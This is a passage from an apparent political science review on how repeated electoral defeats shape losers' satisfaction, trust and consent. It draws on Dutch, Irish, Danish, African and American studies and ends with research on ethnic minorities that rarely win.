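It is harder to explain why satisfaction did not change. The comparison of LL with LW should have shown at least the ordinary gap between winners and losers, which many other surveys have found, but there was no reliable difference. Part of the ordinary gap may exist before anyone votes, because people who support governing parties tend to like the system anyway.

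The 2022 article predicted that both satisfaction and trust would fall. After the results contradicted this, it suggested that satisfaction reflects how democracy has performed, while trust reflects how people expect institutions to behave. In 2017 the same researchers had predicted that only trust would fall, arguing that satisfaction follows short-term performance and trust is a deeper attitude. Neither explanation has been tested on new data.

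The study uses the Netherlands as a hard case. Dutch parties share power, so losers are less thoroughly excluded than in countries like Britain, and an effect found in the Netherlands should be larger elsewhere. Each defeat may be more severe elsewhere, but a large opposition party in a two-party system is more likely to return to office than a small Dutch one, which may make a second defeat easier to bear.

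### Random defeats in Ireland

Voters are not assigned to lose elections at random, and several years of other events separate one election from the next. Kern, Marien and Muradova (2024), in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, tried to avoid both problems with an experiment. In January and February 2019 they recruited 2,146 Irish adults and asked them to vote in three imaginary referendums, on shortening the waiting time for a divorce, lowering the voting age, and removing the constitution's article about women's "life within the home". Irish people often vote on constitutional questions, and the government was planning real referendums on all three proposals.

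Participants read a short text about each proposal and marked a ballot. The researchers then told them whether the majority of several thousand other participants had voted the same way. The researchers had invented these majorities and randomly assigned each person to one of eight records, from three wins to three defeats. The groups had between 249 and 288 members.

After each result, participants rated their willingness to accept and comply with the decision from 1 to 7. They reported their satisfaction with democracy and trust in political institutions before the first vote and again after the last.

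A single defeat had a large effect on acceptance. People who lost the first vote scored 1.79 points lower than people who won it. Among those who lost the third vote, acceptance fell with the number of earlier defeats, and two earlier defeats lowered it by twice as much as one. Satisfaction with referendums as a way of making decisions fell by similar steps. The other measures, with the two system-wide ones shown as changes over the course of the survey, came out like this:

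| Defeats in three votes | Frustration (0–1) | "The process was fair" (1–7) | Change in satisfaction with democracy (0–10 scale) | Change in political trust (0–40 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 5.82 | +0.47 | +0.26 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 5.62 | +0.61 | +0.13 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 5.31 | +0.42 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 5.09 | +0.21 | −0.41 |

Each defeat increased frustration and doubts about fairness by roughly the same amount, which matches the "no extra harm" row in the trust example. The team had expected doubts about fairness to grow much faster after repeated defeats, but they acknowledge that this did not happen.

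They conclude that support for the political system, by contrast, starts to fall only with the third defeat. Losing once or twice made no reliable difference, but losing all three votes lowered satisfaction by 0.26 points and trust by 0.70, compared with winning all three.

These effects are small. The fall in trust is less than 2% of the scale, and the uncertainty range for the effect on satisfaction, 0.02 to 0.50, nearly includes zero. Satisfaction rose in every group, even among those who lost every time, perhaps because taking part reminded them that Irish voters get a direct say. The experiment had no group that skipped the votes, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

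The evidence for a threshold at the third defeat is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because an effect that is not statistically significant after two defeats may still exist. In the table, trust falls a little further with each defeat, by 0.13, 0.19 and 0.35.

Researchers usually want a difference to be at least twice its standard error, a measure of how much it could vary by chance. By a rough calculation from the size and spread of the groups, the drop from two defeats to three is about one and a half times its standard error for trust and just about twice for satisfaction. A threshold is possible for satisfaction, but for trust a steady decline fits equally well.

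Stopping at three votes creates a second ambiguity, because the people who lost all three were also the only ones who never won. The harm might come from three defeats in a row, or from never having a win to show that the system could work for them. Kern and colleagues mention both explanations. A fourth vote would help to separate them, since a person could then win once and lose three times in a row.

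The researchers preregistered a direct test of whether consecutive defeats do more harm than scattered ones. In the article, they moved it to an appendix along with two other hypotheses and reworded the two that remained in the main text.

#### Does losing make the process look unfair?

Kern and colleagues think that people who keep losing protect their self-esteem by blaming the process. On this view, a voter who loses three times would rather believe the process is crooked than accept that most people disagree with her, and her doubts then spread to the whole system.

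The team write in the abstract that perceived fairness "mediated" the effects, meaning that defeats reduced support for the system by making it seem less fair. They later admit that the design cannot establish this, and they had not preregistered the analysis. They randomised defeats but not beliefs about fairness. Those beliefs and support for the system both come after the defeats, and a participant in a bad mood might rate both lower.

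Their results also differ between the two system-wide measures, satisfaction with democracy and trust. Once they hold perceived fairness constant, the number of defeats no longer has a reliable effect on satisfaction. Defeats still lower trust, however, and perceived fairness has no reliable connection with it. Doubts about fairness may therefore explain the loss of satisfaction, but they don't explain the loss of trust well.

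Doubts about fairness can be a reasonable response to losing, rather than a form of self-defence. A participant who expects the public to agree with her 60% of the time would expect only about a 6% chance of losing three unrelated votes, so it is sensible for her to question the results. The suspicious participants were right, since the researchers had made up the results. Real voters who lose repeatedly may also have good evidence that the system is unfair, and a survey cannot easily separate them from voters who are looking for an excuse.

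#### From the experiment to real elections

Participants lost nothing when they were defeated, which probably makes the effects too small, but their three defeats came within minutes of each other, which probably makes the effects too large. Kern and colleagues accept that the effects might weaken or vanish if more time passed between votes.

The invented majorities may also have contradicted what participants knew about public opinion. In a December 2017 poll, only 16% supported lowering the voting age to 16, but the experiment told some participants that most people wanted it. The findings barely changed when the researchers looked only at participants who had received a result contrary to real opinion, on the two proposals for which they had polls. The proposals always appeared in the same order, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of a third defeat from the effect of losing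 on the third topic.

A party that loses an election can contest the next one, but a referendum on the same constitutional question is rarely held again soon. But the losers in one referendum can easily win another. The imaginary majorities had no fixed members, so a participant had no reason to think that the same people had outvoted her each time. The team say they did not try to reproduce the position of a minority excluded by ethnicity or region, whose members have many other reasons for distrust.

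Kern and colleagues describe one rough predecessor to the experiment, a 1999 study by Morrell in which American college students debated and voted on three issues over four weeks. Students who did not get the result they wanted were as satisfied with it and as committed to it as those who did. The study did not assign defeats at random or compare repeated losers with occasional ones, so it is weak evidence against a cumulative effect of defeat. But the students argued in person with the people who outvoted them, which may make defeat easier to accept than a message on a screen does.

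### How long a defeat lasts

Defeats can accumulate only if the effects of one last until the next. The best evidence on how long these effects last comes from Danish local politics. *Danish voters are sore losers* (Ulvgraven, 2019), a news article from Aarhus University, describes a study by Sune Welling Hansen, Robert Klemmensen and Søren Serritzlew. They analysed answers from 900 people surveyed in both 2001 and 2009, each time more than three years after a local election. Voters counted as winners if they supported the mayor's party, and as losers otherwise. Everyone rated local democracy from 0 to 10.

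Losers were still clearly less satisfied than winners three years later. Winners gained little, if anything, from their victory, the reverse of the pattern Esaiasson found across national elections. The two results may be compatible if winners' pleasure fades within months and losers' discontent does not. Serritzlew suggests that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

The researchers asked how people would vote if an election took place the next day, not how they had voted. People unhappy with their town hall are likely to name an opposition party, and they are then counted as losers even if defeat did not cause their dissatisfaction. Restricting the analysis to people who named the same party in both surveys removes much of this problem, and the result still held.

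In the Danish study, dissatisfaction was greatest among people whose party had held the mayor's office and then lost it. This seems to count against extra harm from repeated defeat, because those voters had just moved from winning to losing. Kern and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people who lose twice are less satisfied than people who lose once. Both can be true if repeated losers have the lowest satisfaction while new losers have had the largest drop. In the upper row of the trust example, LL voters have the least trust, although they have less of it to lose from another defeat than WW voters do.

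The study provides little evidence about consecutive defeats in any case, because Denmark held another local election in November 2001, between the two that the researchers studied. Someone who lost both of those elections may have won in 2001.

The Danish result may not contradict the Dutch finding that older defeats had little lasting effect, because the two results concern different situations. Three years after losing the mayor's office, Danish losers still lived under another party's mayor, and their discontent may have come from that. The Dutch comparison of LL with WL voters tests whether an old defeat still matters after another election has taken place. Perhaps discontent lasts as long as a party is in opposition and largely goes away when that ends. If so, the length of time out of office matters more than the number of elections lost.

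### Voters who take defeat hardest

*Losers' dissent* (2025) raises a problem for all comparisons based on real elections. It combines surveys from many countries with panels from Germany and the Netherlands, and finds that the more populist voters were, the more losing lowered their satisfaction with democracy. Populists believe that ordinary people face a corrupt elite, and the study's explanation is that they see an election result as a sign of whether democracy works at all.

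Populist parties often spend long periods in opposition, so the LL group in many countries probably contains more populists than the other groups. In the lower row of the trust example, a defeat lowers trust by 0.8 after a win and by 1.3 after a defeat. Repeated defeat could produce those numbers, but they would also look the same if a defeat always lowered trust by 1.3 among populists and 0.8 among everyone else, and most of the people who lost the previous election were populists. Following individuals over time would not show which explanation is right, because populists would react more strongly to the latest defeat whatever their record.

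In the Dutch data, PVV voters had one defeat and one win, and including them made losing twice look better for trust than losing once. If the party had lost both elections, the same voters could have made a second defeat look far more damaging than it was.

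## Does consent depend on having won before or expecting to win again?

A voter who has lost repeatedly may trust politics less because she remembers losing or because she has stopped expecting to win, and a count of her defeats cannot show which. In Przeworski's inequality, only her future chances matter. Researchers, however, have mostly looked at the past, comparing places where the government has changed hands with places where it has not and inferring losers' expectations from the difference.

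### After a change of government

The largest comparison of this kind comes from Africa. In *Narrowing the Legitimacy Gap*, a 2007 working paper that became a journal article in 2009, Moehler and Lindberg asked whether winners and losers think more alike after power changes hands. They used 44 national surveys that the Afrobarometer polling network ran in 18 countries between 1999 and 2006, with almost 69,000 respondents. Winners were people who felt close to a governing party, losers felt close to any other party, and independents felt close to none.

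For each survey, the analysis first estimated how much more a winner trusted public institutions than a loser with the same age, education, level of poverty and interest in politics. Trust was the average rating, from 0 to 3, of the police, the courts, the army and the electoral commission. The analysis then compared the 44 estimates with four features of the most recent election: whether power changed hands, whether the election was peaceful, whether the losing parties accepted the result, and whether the vote was free and fair.

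Winners trusted institutions reliably more than losers in 35 of the 44 surveys. The predicted gap was 0.398 where the incumbents stayed in office and 0.206 after a full alternation, such as the election of a president from a different party. For simplicity, both figures assume the worst possible election, violent and plainly rigged. For a typical election in the data, the predicted gaps are about 0.34 and 0.15. In both cases, the gap is roughly 0.19 smaller after alternation, or 6% of the scale.

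The gap also narrowed on the other four measures, which covered whether voters can hold leaders to account, whether the authorities have the right to make people obey, support for the constitution, and satisfaction with democracy. Peaceful elections, fair elections and an opposition that accepted the result made no detectable difference on any of the five measures.

Moehler and Lindberg conclude that only alternation moderates opinion, but 44 surveys are too few to support so firm a claim. Their estimated effect of fair elections is close to zero, with a margin of error so wide that the true effect per step on their scale could be three times that of alternation, in either direction. It is safer to conclude that alternation narrows the gap between winners and losers, and that there is too little data to judge the other factors.

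A narrower gap does not mean that losers are happier. Working through the estimates for trust gives these predictions for the authors' typical respondent, a 33-year-old woman in a rural area with primary schooling:

| | Incumbents stay | Full alternation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 1.58 | 1.46 | −0.12 |
| Independents | 1.38 | 1.36 | −0.02 |
| Losers | 1.18 | 1.26 | +0.08 |

The gap in trust between winners and losers narrows more because winners' trust falls than because losers' trust rises, and the losers' gain is too small to distinguish from zero. Compared with independents, however, losers showed a reliable gain in trust after an alternation, while the winners' decline was uncertain. Losers also gave reliably higher ratings for accountability, the constitution and the authorities' right to be obeyed. The last of these is the surveys' closest measure of losers' consent,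 so alternation probably does help, though less through trust than the headline figures suggest.

The mix of voters also differs between the rows of the table. Most voters keep their party, so those who lose in an alternation are mostly people who won the previous election. Where incumbents stay, a typical winner is WW and a typical loser LL, but after an alternation they are LW and WL. In the earlier example in which no defeat does extra harm, trust is 6.0 for WW, 5.6 for LW, 5.2 for WL and 4.8 for LL. The gap between winners and losers is therefore 1.2 without an alternation and 0.4 after one. It is two-thirds smaller even though every defeat lowers trust by the same amount and expectations play no part.

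Moehler and Lindberg think memory is part of the explanation, since new losers keep some goodwill from their time in power and new winners keep some of their old suspicion. They also think that people who have been on both sides learn that defeat is temporary, which is closer to Przeworski's argument. The surveys cannot separate the effect of memory from that of expecting to win again.

The way the effect of an alternation fades fits the memory of having won slightly better than it fits expecting to win again. An alternation two elections back made no reliable difference to the gap. Four countries had two surveys after the same alternation. In Cape Verde, Senegal and Kenya, the gap was wider two and a half to four years after the alternation than it had been within a year and a half of it, but in Mali it did not widen. Where the gap widened, voters presumably still knew that governments could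 lose, but the feelings left over from their party's time in office had had time to wear off.

Afrobarometer interviews new people each time, so it cannot follow the supporters of a fallen government over time. Kerr, Krönke and Wahman (2024), in *Where Are the Sore Losers?*, did so in Zambia, which they class as a competitive authoritarian regime, meaning its elections are real contests but unfair. Before the August 2021 vote, the electoral commission added far more voters to the register in government strongholds than in opposition areas, and used Covid rules to restrict the opposition's campaign. The opposition leader, Hakainde Hichilema, still won by 59% to 39%. President Edgar Lungu first declared that the election had not been free and fair, then conceded.

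The team telephoned about 1,300 Zambians shortly before the vote and again after Hichilema had taken office. Respondents rated the election from 0 (not free and fair) to 3 (completely free and fair), first as a forecast and then as a verdict:

| Intended vote before the election | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hichilema's party (won) | 1.68 | 2.56 | +0.88 |
| Lungu's party (lost) | 2.25 | 2.58 | +0.33 |
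| None, undecided or refused | 2.07 | 2.63 | +0.56 |

In the end, the losers thought as well of the election as the winners did. Kerr and colleagues argue that everyone expected any cheating to favour the government, so its defeat was strong evidence that officials had counted the votes honestly. Lungu had praised the same electoral commission for years, so he could hardly persuade his supporters that the count was dishonest.

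This finding is closer to Przeworski's theory than the Afrobarometer results are. A supporter of the beaten party who thinks the count was honest has some reason to believe her party can win office back, but nobody asked respondents whether they believed this. Ratings might also have risen after a calm election that Lungu won, and the study has no such election for comparison. Some of his supporters may have been reluctant to call the new president's victory unfair. The sample came from two regions and leaned towards government strongholds, so it shows how these voters changed their minds, not what Zambians as a whole thought.

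Botswana is hard to reconcile with the view that consent depends on past alternation in power. The Botswana Democratic Party governed from independence in 1966 until October 2024, when it fell from 38 seats to 4 in a parliament with 61 elected members. President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before the count was complete. Botswana's survey in the first Afrobarometer round, taken while the party was still in power, had one of the smallest trust gaps of the 44 surveys. Opposition supporters had never won a national election at that point, so the experience of winning cannot explain their acceptance of the system.

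### What losers expect next time

None of these studies measured how likely losers thought their side was to win the next election, and almost no other research seems to have done so. Chu and colleagues' paper has "Expecting to Win" in its title, but it uses people's recalled votes. *As time goes by the same sentiments apply* reports that the satisfaction gap stays fairly stable between elections, and suggests that where politics is predictable, voters probably expect to remain winners or losers until the next vote. This is a plausible guess, but it covers only the current term.

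Researchers do have data on a different expectation, whether people thought they would win the election just held. Interviewers for the 1997 Canadian Election Study questioned 3,949 people during the campaign and 3,170 of them again afterwards. Respondents rated each party's chances, nationally and in their own constituency, and said before and after the vote how satisfied they were with democracy.

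The researchers expected losers who had given their party at least an even chance of winning to take defeat harder than those who had expected to lose, but they found no reliable difference. They also looked separately at voters for the Conservatives and Reform, the losing parties with some hope of governing in the near future, and found them still less satisfied than voters for the winning Liberals. Party choice is only a rough guide to whether voters hope to win later, but this is one of the few findings that bear on future prospects.

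After Britain's 2016 referendum, satisfaction with democracy fell by an estimated 3% more among losers who had expected to win, and the stronger their expectation, the larger the effect.

Neither result shows how much a loser's satisfaction depends on her hopes for the next election, because those hopes and her hopes for the last one should have opposite effects. A voter who gave her party a 70% chance and then lost is disappointed, but she is also likely to be more hopeful about the next election than someone who gave the same party 5%. If disappointment lowers her satisfaction and hope raises it, the two effects could cancel out and produce a result like the Canadian one.

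The margin of defeat may not be a better guide, even though a party that lost by one point looks closer to power than one that lost by twenty. A narrow defeat may hurt more, and makes it easier to believe that fraud decided the result. A party may also win a much smaller share of seats than of votes. In 2024 the Botswana Democratic Party won about three in ten votes but only one in fifteen seats.

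The National Party won the most votes in New Zealand's 2017 election and expected to go on governing with New Zealand First, a smaller party, but in October New Zealand First chose Labour instead. An election survey was under way at the time, so Tomic and colleagues could compare 1,019 people questioned before the announcement with 789 questioned after it. Labour and National voters had been about equally satisfied with democracy before the announcement. Afterwards, National voters were 0.30 points less satisfied on a five-point scale, while Labour voters had not changed.

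National's voters became less satisfied as soon as it lost office, even though it was still the largest party in parliament and would have been a serious contender at the next election. Good prospects therefore do not prevent immediate disappointment. They may have limited it, but we can't tell from this survey because it has no comparable group of losers without prospects.

Past alternation is a poor substitute for this missing information, partly because it happens to a whole country, while prospects differ from party to party. Canada's government changed hands in 1993, when the Liberals replaced the Conservatives. The change did not improve the chances of the Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec and could not win a federal majority. Two majority parties can alternate for decades without a permanent minority getting any closer to office.

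Past results can also mislead voters. Hungary's government changed hands in 1994, 1998, 2002 and 2010, so a Hungarian who lost in 2010 had good reason to expect to win again soon. But the new government rewrote the electoral rules and won the next three elections. In Botswana, past results made the opposition's chances look too low. After its twelve straight defeats, the simple learning rule from the loser's calculation gives it a one in 14 chance of winning the next election, but it won power at the thirteenth.

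Alternation could also make losers more content by improving how the country is run. *Electoral Turnovers*, by Marx, Pons and Rollet, uses national elections since 1945 to compare countries where the incumbent side narrowly lost with countries where it narrowly held on. It finds that countries performed better after an alternation. Losers might then trust their institutions more even if their expectations about the next vote haven't changed.

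### Other reasons to accept defeat

Losers may accept defeat simply because they believe in the rules. If so, winning and losing should have little effect on their support for democratic norms, and Tomic and colleagues largely found this across the 35 elections they studied. Their two case studies also support this explanation. In New Zealand, the sudden loss of office did not change National voters' views on majority rule or on strong leaders who bend the rules. The only clear change was that Labour voters, the new winners, became somewhat more tolerant of such leaders.

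In Chile, Gabriel Boric's victory over José Antonio Kast in December 2021 came midway through the second round of a panel survey. Boric's voters trusted the government more after the result, by 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 10, although he would not take office until March. Kast's voters did not trust it any less. Neither side changed its mind about majority rule, minority rights or the need for a parliament.

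In five countries, the team compared answers given in person or by telephone with answers typed in private, and found no consistent sign that people were giving interviewers socially acceptable answers.

The result has two possible explanations. The hopeful one is that citizens hold to democratic norms even when the norms go against their interests. The other is that they follow the norms out of shrewd self-interest. Today's winners respect limits on power because they expect to need that protection when they lose, and losers accept majority rule because they expect to use it when they win. This second explanation requires people to believe that their position could soon change, which the surveys did not measure.

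The choice of countries makes it harder to tell principled losers from calculating ones. The team left out less democratic countries because their argument assumes that governments can change through elections. Most losers in the data therefore had some prospect of winning later, so both kinds would give the same answers. Their answers should differ in a permanent minority, where a calculating member has little reason to agree that the will of the majority should prevail, but a principled one might.

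Another possibility is that elections reassure everyone, whoever wins. *Elections Increase Satisfaction With Democracy* (2025) makes this case with three studies. In the first, 15 surveys in eight European democracies happened to be under way during a parliamentary election, so some of the nearly 17,000 respondents answered before the vote and others after it. Satisfaction with democracy rose by 0.23 points on a 0-to-10 scale on election day, before anyone could know which parties would form the government.

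The second study followed the same people through elections in Canada, Germany, Spain and Switzerland, and their satisfaction rose by 0.40 on average. Among those who had voted early, it rose by 0.54 for people whose party would later enter government and by 0.29 for everyone else. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the losers' rise narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. In the third study, Finns who spent a minute recalling the 2023 election were 0.26 points more satisfied than Finns who spent it reading about types of grass, but the difference did not meet even the lenient significance threshold the researcher had set in advance.

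The Finnish experiment is weak evidence, but the first two studies are hard to dismiss. They suggest that losers may think better of democracy after a defeat than before it. Some of the improvement that Kerr and colleagues saw among Zambia's losers may therefore have come simply from having an election.

Hope might even explain part of the general rise, because coalition talks had not finished when the panel members answered the second time, and many eventual losers could still expect to share power. The researcher tested other explanations on the interrupted surveys. Trust in politicians and satisfaction with the economy rose on election day, but happiness and trust in other people did not change. This suggests that people felt politicians were listening and things were going well, though it does not rule out hope.

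Agreement with the government's policies may matter more than past or expected wins. A voter whose views are close to the government's loses little when her own party is out of office. This fits Curini and colleagues' finding that winning twice was associated with higher satisfaction only among people very close to the government. On this account, losers' discontent depends mainly on how much they disagree with the government, and little on how often they have lost or whether they expect to win.

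Losing voters who are close to the government's position usually also support parties with good prospects of winning later. Suppose the middle voter is at 5 on a left–right scale from 0 to 10, and a centre-right government is at 6. A supporter of a centre-left party at 4 is two points from the government, and her party needs to persuade only a few voters to win next time. A supporter of a party at 1 is five points away, and her party has little hope of leading a government. If the first voter is more content than the second, either her closeness to the government or her party's better prospects could explain it.

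To test whether consent depends on expecting to win or on being close to the government's policies, we can compare voters who have one without the other. A supporter of a radical party that leads the polls is far from the government on policy but hopeful about winning, while a supporter of a tiny centrist party is close to the government on policy but backs a party with almost no chance of leading it. The first should accept defeat more readily if consent depends on expectation, and the second should if it depends on policy.

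Cruz and Dausgaard (2025), in *Elected Losers. How Party Performance Affects Legislators’ Satisfaction with Democracy*, studied 8,141 Latin American legislators. Those whose party went into opposition or lost seats became less satisfied with democracy and trusted elections less, even though they had all won seats themselves. The effect also held in well-established democracies, where the chance of returning to power is usually real. If the prospect of winning later consoles losers, it should console politicians most, because they know their party's chances better than most voters do and their careers depend on them.

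This is a problem for the view that the prospect of winning later keeps losers content. It is less of a problem for Przeworski's theory, which is about whether parties obey the result. A legislator can resent an election and still turn up to vote. Interviews with opposition members suggested that they often expressed their frustration by complaining about their own party. But the study shows that losing affects even people who know politics well and hold a seat.

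### Isolating expectation

An experiment could vary the chance of winning later while keeping everything else the same. Groups of participants could vote on how to share real money, with each member of the winning side getting €10 and each member of the losing side €2. Before a second vote on the same terms, each loser would choose whether to accept the result. Those who accept would keep their €2 and take part in the second vote. Those who reject it would leave with €6 in total, which represents the net value of a revolt.

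The computer then regroups the participants for the second vote and tells each loser the true chance that it will place her on the larger side. The researchers assign that chance at random. With a chance of p, accepting is worth 2 + 10p + 2(1 − p), or 4 + 8p, on average:

| Chance of winning the second vote | Average value of accepting | Value of rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €4.00 | €6.00 |
| 10% | €4.80 | €6.00 |
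| 25% | €6.00 | €6.00 |
| 50% | €8.00 | €6.00 |

If losers consent only because they may win later, most should reject the result when their chance of doing so is 0% or 10% and accept it when the chance is 50%. Anyone who accepts at 0% gives up €2 for certain, so respecting the vote is worth at least €2 to her, and a taste for gambling can't explain her choice.

The experiment could test the effect of having won before by opening with a practice vote that the computer arranges for half the participants to win and half to lose. If having won before matters in itself, the winners should accept the later defeat more often than the losers at the same value of p. In Przeworski's model, the practice vote should make no difference, because everyone already knows the odds.

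Another group would face the same sums of money, but these would be awarded by lot instead of by vote. If people accept defeat more often in a vote than in a draw, voting itself creates some obligation. Przeworski doubts that voting has this effect.

By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 390 people in each of two groups to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between them. They need about four times as many people in total to find out whether the chance of winning matters more to people who have lost before, because they must compare one difference with another.

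An experiment with six euros at stake is a poor model of a revolt, and strangers in an online group do not share a language or a history. Researchers would have to check the finding among real voters with a panel survey. After each election, they would ask respondents how likely their party is, from 0 to 100, to be in government after the next election, and at any time in the next 20 years. They would also ask whether respondents accept the election result, whether they would obey a law they opposed, and how fair they think the vote was.

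The researchers could then show half of the losers, chosen at random, an accurate figure for how often parties in the same position have returned to office. If the figure is 40%, a loser who had guessed 10% learns that her prospects are better than she thought, and one who had guessed 80% learns that they are worse. If consent depends on expecting to win again, acceptance should rise in the first case and fall in the second. A change of mood could not easily produce both results, because everyone shown the figure reads the same sentence.

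Real events could provide a similar test if they change a party's prospects without changing who governs. For example, three opposition parties in Botswana formed an alliance in 2012, two years before the next election, and the alliance took power in 2024. A new electoral threshold that shuts out small parties or a court ruling that bans a party could also work. Interviews in the days before and after such an announcement would allow the comparison that Tomic and colleagues made in New Zealand, but with a party's prospects changing instead of the government.

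The panel would also need many extra interviews with permanent minorities, because a national sample of 2,000 contains only about 100 members of a group that makes up 5% of the population. Among losers, members of such groups should give the answers closest to zero on the question about the next 20 years.

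## How do ethnic and regional minorities that rarely win regard the regime?

The attitudes of permanent minorities should show how far people accept defeat when they have no hope of winning later. Researchers first have to identify which groups usually lose. Official results help little because ballots do not record voters' ethnicity.

### Counting defeats by group

Hajnal (2009), in *Who Loses in American Democracy?*, proposed calculating, for each election, the share of voters in each demographic group who backed a losing candidate. He used the whole series of Voter News Service exit polls, which questioned Americans as they left polling stations, and a sample of mayoral elections. For example, if 100 Black and 900 white voters choose a governor, and the winner receives 10 Black votes and 520 white votes, then 90% of the Black voters and 42% of the white voters have lost.

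African Americans were consistently more likely than other groups to end up losing. Good Authority's *African American Voters as Superlosers* (2009) reports the figures for what Hajnal called superlosers, people whose candidates for president, Congress and governor all lost in the same year:

| Group | Superlosers |
|---|---|
| African Americans | 41% |
| Asian Americans | 14% |
| Whites | 9% |
| Latinos | 4% |
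| Democrats | 24% |
| Liberals | 21% |

A voter who casts three unrelated votes, each with a 45% chance of losing, loses all three about 9% of the time, which matches the white figure. But most people vote for the same party for every office, so they often lose several contests at once. This explains part of the Black figure, since Black voters are overwhelmingly Democrats. A wide gap remained, however, after Hajnal allowed for party, ideology, income and other characteristics. He points to winner-take-all elections, the unity of Black voters, and the sharp divide between them and white voters. Geography probably contributes too, because more than half of Black Americans live in the South, where Republicans have won most recent statewide contests.

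For a single office the count can swing wildly. National exit polls for two presidential elections show how many voters in each group backed the main losing candidate:

| | 2004 (Bush beat Kerry) | 2008 (Obama beat McCain) |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 88% | 4% |
| White voters | 41% | 55% |
| Latino voters | 53% | 31% |
| Asian American voters | 56% | 35% |

Black voters were the group most likely to back the losing presidential candidate in 2004 and the least likely in 2008. Hajnal gets a steadier measure by counting several offices over many years, but his data end before Obama's victories.

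The exception in his results was the House of Representatives, where Black voters were most likely to be on the winning side. He attributes this to how district boundaries are drawn. For example, in a state with 300 Black voters, all Democrats, and 700 white voters, a quarter of them Democrats, the Democrats would have 475 of 1,000 votes. They would lose every statewide election, and so would every Black voter. But if the state were divided into ten districts of 100 voters, three of them with 60 Black voters each, Democrats would win those three by 70 votes to 30, and 180 of the 300 Black voters would elect their candidate.

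But the other seven districts are now safely Republican, so a party with 47.5% of the vote holds three seats in ten. A Black voter in one of that party's three districts counts as a winner in Hajnal's measure but may still have a representative who is always in the minority in Congress. How much a vote counts also depends on the voter's state and district. Kennedy-Shaffer (2025), in *One Person, How Many Votes?*, proposes ways to measure how much this weighting distorts the influence of demographic groups. A group can therefore lose because most people disagree with it or because its votes count for less where its members live, and Hajnal's measure doesn't separate the two.

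### From lost votes to lost policies

Losing an election matters less if the government does what the losers want anyway. In *Dangerously Divided* (2020), Hajnal examined whether it does. According to Clark's *A Nation Dangerously Divided*, an article from Hajnal's university, he used surveys of about half a million Americans on whether the government should spend more or less in 11 areas, and checked whether federal spending later moved the way they wanted. Black respondents were 5% more likely than white respondents to see their preference ignored. No other pair of groups he compared, such as rich and poor or liberals and conservatives, differed by as much.

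This gap is far smaller than the one between 41% and 9%. Black and white Americans often want the same thing from the budget, and two people who want more health spending in the same year get the same result. This makes it hard to interpret the article's claim that the government gives Black preferences less weight even when they match white ones. Hajnal is more concerned that a small disadvantage on every issue, year after year, adds up.

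The policy gap was large when Republicans held the presidency and Congress, smaller when a Democratic president faced a Republican Congress, and absent when Democrats held both. Hajnal (2020), in *Democratic Party Control and Equality in Policy Responsiveness*, finds that minorities also lose out more often in local and state policy.

Black Americans are repeated losers in many periods, but in national politics they are not strictly a permanent minority, because they belong to a coalition that regularly wins. The label fits better in some states, such as Mississippi, where about 38% of people are Black and Republicans have won every election for governor since 2003. Hajnal points out that white Americans cast over 70% of votes nationwide, so a white majority that voted together could shut minorities out of most decisions.

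Hajnal suggested that constant losing could lead to disillusionment, but his count used exit polls of how people voted and did not measure how losing affected them. Good Authority asked at the time how superloser status shapes people's views. Surveys of trust in the federal government, such as the long series by the Pew Research Center, suggest a partial answer. Black Americans' trust has tended to rise when a Democrat takes the White House and fall when a Republican does. Ordinary election losers follow the same pattern, and it shows little sign of disillusionment building up over decades.

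### What surveys find among ethnic minorities

In *Can Institutions Build Unity in Multiethnic States?*, Elkins and Sides (2007) analysed surveys from 51 multiethnic states and found that ethnic minorities were generally less attached to the state than majorities, meaning that they identified with it less and took less pride in it. The difference varied a great deal between groups and countries. People can consent to a regime without feeling attached to the state. A Catalan, for example, may feel no pride in Spain and still regard its elections as binding.

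They also tested two popular remedies. Federalism gives a regional minority its own government, and proportional representation gives its party seats in line with its votes. Both should help if exclusion from power alienates minorities, but both had mixed effects at best.

Ruiz Rufino (2008), in *Satisfaction with Democracy in Post-Communist Multi-Ethnic Countries*, used surveys from seven countries between 1997 and 2000 and found that minorities were more satisfied with democracy in parliamentary systems where they had a voice in the legislature than in presidential systems where they had no seat. They were also more satisfied under more proportional electoral systems. His explanation, that proportional rules raise an ethnic party's expectation of taking part in decisions, is close to Przeworski's. Ruiz-Rufino (2013), in *Satisfaction with Democracy in Multi-ethnic Countries*, studied the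 same question for multiethnic countries in general.

Seven countries are a weak basis for comparing constitutions, since each provides only one combination of institutions. In those years, parties of the Hungarian minority were also in government in Romania (from 1996) and Slovakia (from 1998). A minority may be satisfied because its party holds office, in which case the constitution may explain less of that satisfaction. The two teams also measured different things, and a minority with seats in parliament could plausibly become happier with how democracy works without feeling more pride in the country.

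Hänni (2017), in *Responsiveness*, offers an explanation for the mixed evidence on institutions, in which she includes Ruiz-Rufino's article. She argues that minorities' support for the political system depends on how institutions work in practice, above all on whether governments act on what minorities want. A government that follows the middle voter will ignore a minority whose preferences differ, even under proportional rules, because parliaments still pass laws by simple majority. She compared 28 ethno-national minority groups with the majorities around them and found that the minorities supported the political system less, partly because policy responded to them less.

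Responsiveness explains only part of the difference between how content minorities and the majority are, so getting the policies it wants would not fully make up for how rarely a minority's party wins. Something else also contributes, such as discrimination or the feeling of not belonging. Hänni (2018), in *Inclusion and responsiveness*, separates two benefits of representation. Having members of its own group in parliament may make a minority feel included, and it may also change policy. Earlier researchers had used the number of minority representatives to stand for both.

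Small samples limit all of this research. If a national survey reaches 150 members of a minority, percentages based on their answers have a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points, so an ordinary winner–loser gap would be hard to detect in one country. Pooling countries solves that problem but averages over groups in very different positions, from the Swedish speakers of Finland, whose party has often sat in government, to minorities that no governing party will work with.

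In a 2010 study, the political scientist Rahsaan Maxwell found that British Muslims trusted the government at least as much as Christians did, and linked this to the large share of Muslims who were born abroad. Migrants may compare British institutions with those of the country they left. Juon, in *Inclusion, Recognition, and Inter-Group Comparisons* (2023), argues that comparison matters for settled minorities too. He argues that a constitution that names a minority and guarantees it a share of power does most to reduce its grievances, but also draws attention to who got more. A group may then resent having less than another minority in the same country, or than its own kin across the border, even if its own terms are generous.

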